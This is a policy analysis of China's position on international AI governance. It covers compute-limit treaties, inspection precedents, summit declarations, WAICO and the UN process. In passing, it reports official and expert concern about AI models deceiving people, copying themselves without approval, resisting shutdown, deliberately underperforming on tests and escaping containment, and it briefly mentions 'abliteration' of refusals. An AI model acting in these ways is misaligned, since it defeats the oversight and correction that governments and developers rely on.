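The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the draft by Scher and colleagues, or to any comparable plan for internationally verified limits on training compute.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists since 2017. None of the official statements it quotes mentions a limit on compute or foreign inspection of data centres. MIRI's researchers also wrote the draft treaty, so they had good reason to include an official endorsement of compute limits if they knew of one.

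Some Chinese statements come close to endorsing international limits on compute and are easy to misread as doing so. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", but he did not say who should have that power. In July 2026 Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. A government could do everything Xi described within its own borders, using its own officials.

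China has not said whether it would accept international limits on compute, so any claim that it would sign a treaty is a guess. But its silence does not amount to a refusal, because no American government has offered it such a treaty, and governments seldom reply to think-tank drafts or reveal their terms before a negotiation.

### What Chinese scientists have endorsed

Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Because the pause was meant to be public and verifiable, it is the closest thing to a training limit that a leading Chinese scientist has supported. Zeng also signed a statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear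 war.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings, held since 2023, at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, helps to convene them. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. They also said that governments should register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and that access to world markets should depend on meeting international standards.

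Registration is much weaker than a cap, because each government would learn about large training runs on its own territory but the runs could still go ahead. In Venice that September, the participants called for research into a harder problem, how states could verify each other's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, this time on how AI systems behave.

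Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and spoke of "existential risks". Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, has called existing international agreements fragmented. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has argued publicly that China and the United States should cooperate on AI risks, which is a much more general position than supporting limits on training.

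These experts are close to the government. Yao, Xue and Zeng all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. Their statements show that a Chinese expert can publicly support international verification, apparently without losing official standing. But the statements do not commit any ministry, and Beijing can let its experts explore an idea abroad and later disown it without consequence.

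In Shanghai in July 2026, several people told Alvin Wang Graylin, who contributed to the Asia Society's report on a conference there, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Graylin and colleagues call this the most concrete opening for a multilateral agreement that he found. The report doesn't name these people, so readers can't tell how many were officials.

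The people in Shanghai discussed common tests for finished AI models. These tests need no register of chips, and a laboratory could pass all of them and then train a model ten times larger. The comparison with the IAEA can therefore mislead, because that agency is best known for counting nuclear material and sending inspectors to check the count.

Several people at Chinese laboratories also objected to limiting compute. They told Graylin that scarce chips make AI less safe because developers cut corners on testing, and that Washington would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. This argument serves their own interests, and a laboratory with more chips might use them all to build a bigger model. Still, the argument suggests that Chinese developers would associate a compute limit with export controls.

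Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators still understood AI safety mainly as control of information, and Graylin expected proposals about losing control of AI to make little progress. Paul Triolo, writing in the same report, was more hopeful and saw Xi's remarks on safety as groundbreaking. Their disagreement matters for a treaty like MIRI's because a government has little reason to accept such intrusive limits unless it fears losing control of AI.

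### Inspections that China has accepted

China has accepted foreign inspectors under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and it has signed a test-ban treaty that provides for inspections. The terms of these treaties are better evidence of whether it would accept international limits on compute than its speeches about AI are.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. Unlike members without nuclear weapons, China does not have to open all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and no treaty lets foreign inspectors count its warheads. Under a "voluntary offer" agreement in force since 1989, China lists civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The agency has chosen only a handful. An additional protocol, in force since 2002, mainly requires China to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have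 no nuclear weapons.

China has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to all its members. It ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States, and declared former weapons production facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has since carried out hundreds of inspections in China, many of them at ordinary commercial plants. These inspections are routine and follow agreed procedures, and most last no more than a few days.

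The convention also allows "challenge inspections", in which one member demands a visit to any site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. During the negotiations China pressed for protection against abuse of this power, and inspected states won the right to shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so China's response to one is untested.

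The 1993 *Yinhe* dispute helps to explain China's caution. The United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, Saudi officials searched the ship with American experts present and found none. Chinese commentators still cite the case as proof that American intelligence is a poor basis for an inspection.

China raised the same concern in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It wanted a two-thirds vote before inspectors could visit the site of a suspected explosion, but settled for 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. China agreed to host eleven monitoring stations and a laboratory. It signed the treaty on the first day, 24 September 1996, as did the United States. Neither has ratified it, and the treaty cannot take effect until both do, so inspections under it cannot yet take place.

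China has accepted intrusive inspections of civilian industry when the rules applied equally to all countries, an international body carried out the inspections, and procedures limited what inspectors could see. It also acted at about the same time as the United States on the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties. A compute agreement that bound China first, or relied on American accusations to start an inspection, would go against that record.

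### How far the comparison holds

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive items on the nuclear suppliers' list, while only one to three companies carry out each of many steps in making AI chips. Inspectors could track most new chips from the factories that make them. But some of those factories are now Chinese, so Beijing would have to let inspectors count what they produce.

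Checking how people use the chips is much harder. A seismometer can detect a sizeable nuclear explosion from another continent, but the only outward signs of a training run are heat and electricity use, which a data centre also produces when it is answering customers' questions. The operator can switch between the two in moments, so a visit of a few days, like those made to chemical plants, would prove little about the rest of the year. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing access, which is more than China has accepted in its chemical plants.

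Belfield describes a proposal to check for undeclared training runs by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run. The auditor would learn nothing about the computation itself, so the method would protect a company's trade secrets and might suit China better than resident inspectors. But both governments would first have to trust the hardware that produced the answers, and the H20 affair shows how quickly China can come to suspect an American chip.

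China would also be giving up much more by limiting AI training than it did by giving up chemical weapons, which had little military value for it by the 1990s. Beijing treats AI as central to its economy and its armed forces. It may therefore respond to a training limit more as it has to inspection of its nuclear arsenal, which it does not allow, than as it has to inspection of its pesticide factories.

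Scher and colleagues expect intermediate steps to be necessary and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. China's record partly supports this order. China could begin by keeping its own register of large data centres and training runs and exchanging agreed figures with other governments, which would resemble the declarations it already makes about its chemical industry. It has no precedent for stationing foreign inspectors permanently in a data centre.

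## Which AI safety declarations has China signed?

China has signed three of the five main declarations on civilian AI that governments have produced at international summits and meetings since 2023. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not in Seoul, and it has not joined the Paris Call of November 2026. The commitments it signed are much weaker than limits on AI training, and China has not said whether it would accept such limits.

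| Declaration | Convenor | Did China attend? | Did China sign? | Main promises | Binding or checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK | Yes | Yes | Study the risks of advanced AI together; develop national policies | Neither |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Yes | No | Identify thresholds for severe risks; share testing methods | Neither |
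| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | Yes | Yes | Make AI open, inclusive and safe; narrow digital divides | Neither |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | Barely, by one account | Yes | Widen access to AI; cooperate voluntarily | Neither |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Not named among participants | No | Evaluate models by common methods; report incidents; be able to shut models down | Not binding; outside evaluation "where appropriate" |

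Participating governments published the signatories for Bletchley, Seoul and the Paris Call. For the other two, Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that China signed the Paris summit statement, and The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), quoting an official release, lists China among the endorsers in New Delhi.

### Bletchley and Seoul

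China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people failed to control them. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances, so China could sign without changing any domestic rule.

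Britain invited China but did not list it among the "like-minded" participants on the second day, and China was missing from the official photograph. China's science ministry later said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day (The Japan Times, 2023). Ten governments and the EU backed a separate statement on testing new models, but China did not.

At the Seoul summit six months later, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, so it had no part in the declaration that ten countries and the EU adopted at the leaders' session the day before. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the 27 countries and the EU in signing the statement issued there.

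The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than the Bletchley Declaration by describing two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping terrorists and other non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and scientists to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. A threshold might be a test score showing that a model gives a novice substantial help in growing a dangerous virus.

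They also accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of risky models developed in their countries, and planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. They hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready by the next summit.

Beijing does not appear to have explained why it didn't sign. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government said only that China had joined the discussions and that Britain looked forward to more. China may have disliked the thresholds, or it may not have wanted to endorse a process whose leaders' session had excluded it. The signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so they would have been hard to dismiss as a Western group.

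Disbelief in the risks is unlikely to be why China refused. In September 2026, TC260, its main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published an AI safety framework that lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. According to MIRI's updated memo, the framework also covers reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly in tests and breaking out of containment. These behaviours are close to the second danger that ministers described in Seoul. However, the framework came more than two years later, and a government can recognise a danger without wanting to negotiate thresholds for it with others.

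### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, China signed the Paris declaration on AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights-based", ethical, safe and trustworthy, but their main concern was access. They promised to narrow digital divides and favoured open models where national rules allowed them. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on security and to share achievements in AI, according to RTHK (2025).

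Britain complained that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain's objection has some merit, because the statement did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. China signed the Paris statement, which covered dangerous models in less depth than the Seoul statement it had declined to sign.

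China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, as did the United States, Britain and Russia. The declaration had 88 endorsers at first (86 countries and two international organisations), and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The endorsers backed wider access to AI and respect for national sovereignty but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

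One participant described Chinese attendance in New Delhi as "almost nonexistent". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes the remark and attributes the low attendance to Chinese New Year, which fell in the same week. This is an outsider's explanation, but it is plausible, and China's endorsement makes a boycott unlikely.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Neither includes China, the United States or any Chinese company. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but did not sign.

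The signatories promised more than those of the earlier declarations:

- Governments, researchers and developers would create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publish the findings that are not sensitive.
- Developers would disclose known risks and be able to shut down their models, even during training.
- Governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting serious dangers.

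They also agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but had not yet decided whether this needed a new international mechanism. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak.

Beijing seems to have made no public comment on the Call, and it is unclear whether France invited China. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which summarises the French presidency's account of who attended, mentions no Chinese participant. The Call remains open to new signatories.

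A week later, on 16 November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and warned against "exclusive groupings". According to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, she was answering a journalist's question about a different agreement, in which the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains. UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reports her words without the question, so they are easy to mistake for China's answer to the Paris Call. Her objection might also apply to the Call, but she didn't say so.

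The Call's treatment of open-weight models may also have contributed to China's absence, but this is a guess, and a weak explanation. Signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Chinese companies publish many of the world's most widely used open models. According to CISS, Tsinghua University's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying argued at the 2025 Paris summit that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the secrecy of some large companies' models was more worrying. But the signatories also promised to preserve the benefits of open models, and they included the French company Mistral AI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which both depend on such models.

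### Equal rights to develop AI

In his speech at Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui said that all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. He was repeating a principle from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published a few weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance.

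The United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit, so Wu's listeners could easily have taken this as a complaint about the controls. But reports of the speech don't quote him mentioning chips.

The governments at Bletchley didn't adopt his wording. They agreed that inclusive AI and bridging the digital divide were important, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their abilities in AI. Washington could sign this without difficulty because, unlike a *right* to develop AI, it gives China no grounds to object when another country withholds chips.

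China has since kept to the principle. In June 2026 Mao said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Xi's warning about historical injustice the following month made the same point more forcefully. Wu had also called for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available to the public, but China has become more guarded about this. Its draft export catalogue would require companies to get a licence before publishing a new top model, even if the licence was automatic.

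Chinese officials now talk more about losing control of AI. Wu had already called for a system to test and assess AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In September 2026, when asked about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down, Guo Jiakun said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against AI getting out of control. He did not endorse a slowdown, and he called the United Nations the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

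### Scientists and safety institutes

Chinese scientists have taken part in some of the technical work that came out of the summits. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Zeng Yi represented China on the panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. China also supported the second edition, published in February 2026, which the United States declined to back.

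This participation shows that Beijing is willing to have the risks assessed jointly. It requires little else of China, because the report reviews published research, makes no policy recommendations, and gives no one the power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

China has been largely absent from governments' joint testing work. In Seoul, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed to cooperate on safety science, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). This led to an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, but China was not a founding member. Members run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which helps them tell whether the model is less safe in some languages than others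 or the testers just set it up differently.

At that time China had no single institute to send. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing organisations that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, but it relies on its members to test models and has no known power to make a company submit one. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and employs its own researchers to test leading models, often before release.

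The Paris Call's signatories want to build on the same network of institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China would be joining common tests that others had largely designed. It could still contribute a good deal because its laboratories know their own models best.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies have sometimes gone further than their government. In Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is a stricter promise than any government made at the five meetings.

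Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu and several companies from other countries missed the deadline. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and no inspector checks whether they comply.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about how their models work. These commitments covered far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments, but did not include a promise to withhold dangerous models.

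Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviour of AI. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* page lists him in a personal capacity, so his signature does not bind the company.

### Does China sign only what costs nothing?

None of the three declarations China has signed so far obliges it to do anything specific, as critics often point out. The same is true of most of the texts the other major powers have signed.

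| Declaration | China | United States | UK | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | Yes (Dutch list) | Yes | No |

China and the United States have each signed three of the five declarations. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that their rivalry weakens regulation in both countries and reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". The table fits that argument better than the idea that China is unusually evasive.

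The obligations in each text also don't explain which ones China turned down. The Seoul statement was voluntary, and China could have signed it, as the United States did, without accepting any outside control over its laboratories.

The critics' best evidence is the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. China had no part in negotiating it. The contrast is limited, though, because signing does not bind a government until it ratifies, and the treaty allows exemptions for national security.

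The two texts that China turned down deal more specifically with testing dangerous models than the three it signed, and far fewer governments backed them than backed the Paris and New Delhi declarations. China might object to the content, to the group of governments behind the texts, or to both. If the United Nations, where China says AI governance belongs, hosted negotiations on thresholds like those discussed in Seoul, China's response would help show which.

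## Which international institutions does China favour?

China says that countries should govern AI through the United Nations, where every state can take part. It has published several proposals for doing so since 2023. In July 2026 it founded its own AI organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. Beijing presents WAICO as support for the UN's work, but some critics see it as a rival.

### What each proposal added

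Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In it, China supported UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI, and proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. China also asked countries that supply AI abroad to respect their customers' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain.

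China drafted the UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. Capacity-building means giving a country the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology for itself. In the resolution, China expressed the principle of equal rights as a request for help. China's earlier resolutions on peaceful uses of technology had split the Assembly. This time it left out any mention of coercive measures and asked for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which the United States could interpret in its own way.

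China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which describes AI as an "international public good". The plan was more practical than the Initiative. China proposed writing technical standards through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, and sharing information about AI threats. It also backed a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly set up both a month later.

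Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that November, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the next World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 with his first keynote in the event's nine-year history. Much of the speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), restated earlier positions. But he also called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", and for governments to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

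Xi called for monitoring and emergency systems and, in the same passage, urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. A government that endorsed the whole passage would therefore be criticising American chip controls as well as supporting AI safety.

Xi also made some specific promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars;
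- AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

These offers are modest. The 1,000 training places a year average fewer than ten per developing country. None of the three promises includes chips or computing time, which China itself is short of.

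Around the time of the conference, China's NDRC issued a plan for cooperation on AI development, and its Cyberspace Administration issued an initiative on governing AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

### Sovereignty, equality, supply chains and the UN

Chinese officials use "sovereignty" in these proposals to mean both that foreign AI suppliers must obey local law and that each government may regulate AI in its own way. Few governments would dispute the first meaning, but the second worries human rights groups. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that in practice it means deferring to state control of information.

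In Shanghai, Xi spoke of the diversity of civilisations instead of sovereignty. The older wording still appears elsewhere, for example in an AI declaration by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. Its members agreed to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Xi asked all countries to do almost exactly the same, but without the condition about sovereignty.

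China now applies the principle of equality mainly by offering training and technology to developing countries. The offer appeals to governments without leading AI companies, and most governments are in that position. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes, however, that China's claim to belong to the developing world gets harder to sustain as its economic power grows. She also doubts that Beijing would put respect for diversity ahead of its political interests. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese models by building a language model on its own government data and minority languages.

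China is most flexible about the clause on supply chains. It included the clause in its own Initiative but left it out of the UN resolution that the United States co-sponsored. The United States would have been very unlikely to endorse a sentence that China would later quote against US chip controls. China does not need to avoid the subject with friendlier governments. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November 2026, the Iranian diplomat Mohammad Reza Ghaebi warned that "unilateral coercive measures" would widen technological gaps between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

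Chinese officials describe the UN's role in slightly different ways, but the differences are too small to show a change of policy. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the NDRC, called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance. A month later Xi spoke only of its "important role". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have a central role and welcomed talks with Washington.

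China has good reasons to prefer the UN, since each country has one vote in the General Assembly and most members are developing countries. By contrast, China was not invited to the Seoul leaders' session, where a small group of governments adopted a declaration.

### China's part in the UN process

In Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for its two new AI bodies, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners to exchange views.

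In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two members are Chinese, the most any country may have. They are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Like all the members, they serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their government.

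China's vice minister of science and technology promoted the country's role in UN-led AI frameworks at a UN meeting on 5 May, according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026).

The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network.

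There is little public evidence of what China proposed in Geneva, but its emphasis on development is close to what many governments say they want from the UN. Graylin and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions, governments gave priority to capacity-building, while most non-government groups put safety first.

Caster says that, among UN processes, China prefers those that governments control to "multistakeholder" ones, such as the Internet Governance Forum, in which companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside officials. However, China's 2025 action plan did support governance platforms with many kinds of participants. The preference matters for AI because most of the people who understand the leading models work for companies.

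### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious AI incidents and near misses. Others at the summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

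Guterres gave more detail at the UN Security Council the next day, asking for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He said AI companies must be accountable too (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

Beijing does not appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to a reply came two months earlier, when Guo responded to American warnings about AI by saying that all countries should build a governance framework on "broad-based consensus", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

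China and Guterres both want a global framework, and Xi had asked for one "at an early date". But Guterres set a deadline and asked for independent oversight, while neither Xi nor Guo mentioned outside checks. The insistence on consensus could also be an obstacle, because any one government could then delay or weaken the framework. In late 2026 the United States was openly hostile to strong regulation, so China could support Guterres's goal knowing that Washington would probably block it.

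### How WAICO works

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the regional grouping in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, a European standards office in China.

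| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
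| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A 38th country signed later. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories have nearly half the world's land and people. Their share of the world's people is closer to 40 per cent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. None of the 37 is a major Western democracy. India and Thailand are not among them either, although the Thai prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony the day after the signing.

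WAICO's draft agreement creates a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Any state may join. WAICO covers only civilian AI, according to Orda.kz's report *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

WAICO has three priorities. It is supposed to help members build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges, and to match countries that need AI applications with those that can supply them. It is also supposed to support the UN, partly by helping carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation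 Organization Established* (2026).

WAICO has no known power to inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or punish a member. It is less clear whether the Council can bind a member that disagrees, because published summaries don't describe how it votes. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said in 2025 that the organisation would start with technical and ethical guidelines, which are usually voluntary.

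An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argued that a world AI organisation should harmonise safety standards, collect incident reports, coordinate enforcement and help developing countries obtain technology. WAICO's published aims include standards and access to technology, but not incident reporting or enforcement.

Members are still bringing the agreement into effect. In early November 2026, China became the first of the 38 members to approve it, through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement itself took effect that day, but it may have confused the agreement with Russia's acceptance. WAICO's budget and leadership remain unclear.

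### Rival or supplement?

Those who see WAICO as a rival to the UN think China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. Caster calls WAICO a parallel institution under Beijing's leadership. He thinks it could succeed without replacing the UN, by making China's approach seem normal to members, who would then promote that approach in more influential forums.

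Others see WAICO as a supplement to the UN's work because it offers developing countries much the same help as the UN's proposed Global Fund. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy. But a Secretary-General can't easily snub a permanent member of the Security Council, so his attendance is weak evidence of how the UN and WAICO will work together.

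The agreement is weak evidence for the second view. It commits WAICO to supporting the UN and lets anyone join, but a rival to the UN would have good reason to use the same language. WAICO's work programme would be more informative, but there isn't much of one yet. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. If so, it isn't taking work away from the UN for now.

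Conflict is most likely over technical standards. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). WAICO could bring 38 countries into such a system at once. It could also adopt Chinese risk categories first, and the UN would then have to persuade those countries to change. As of early December, WAICO did not appear to have published any standards.

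If the UN creates its Global Fund and China pays into both the fund and the Shanghai-based WAICO, that would also support the view that WAICO supplements the UN. Funding only WAICO would support the critics.

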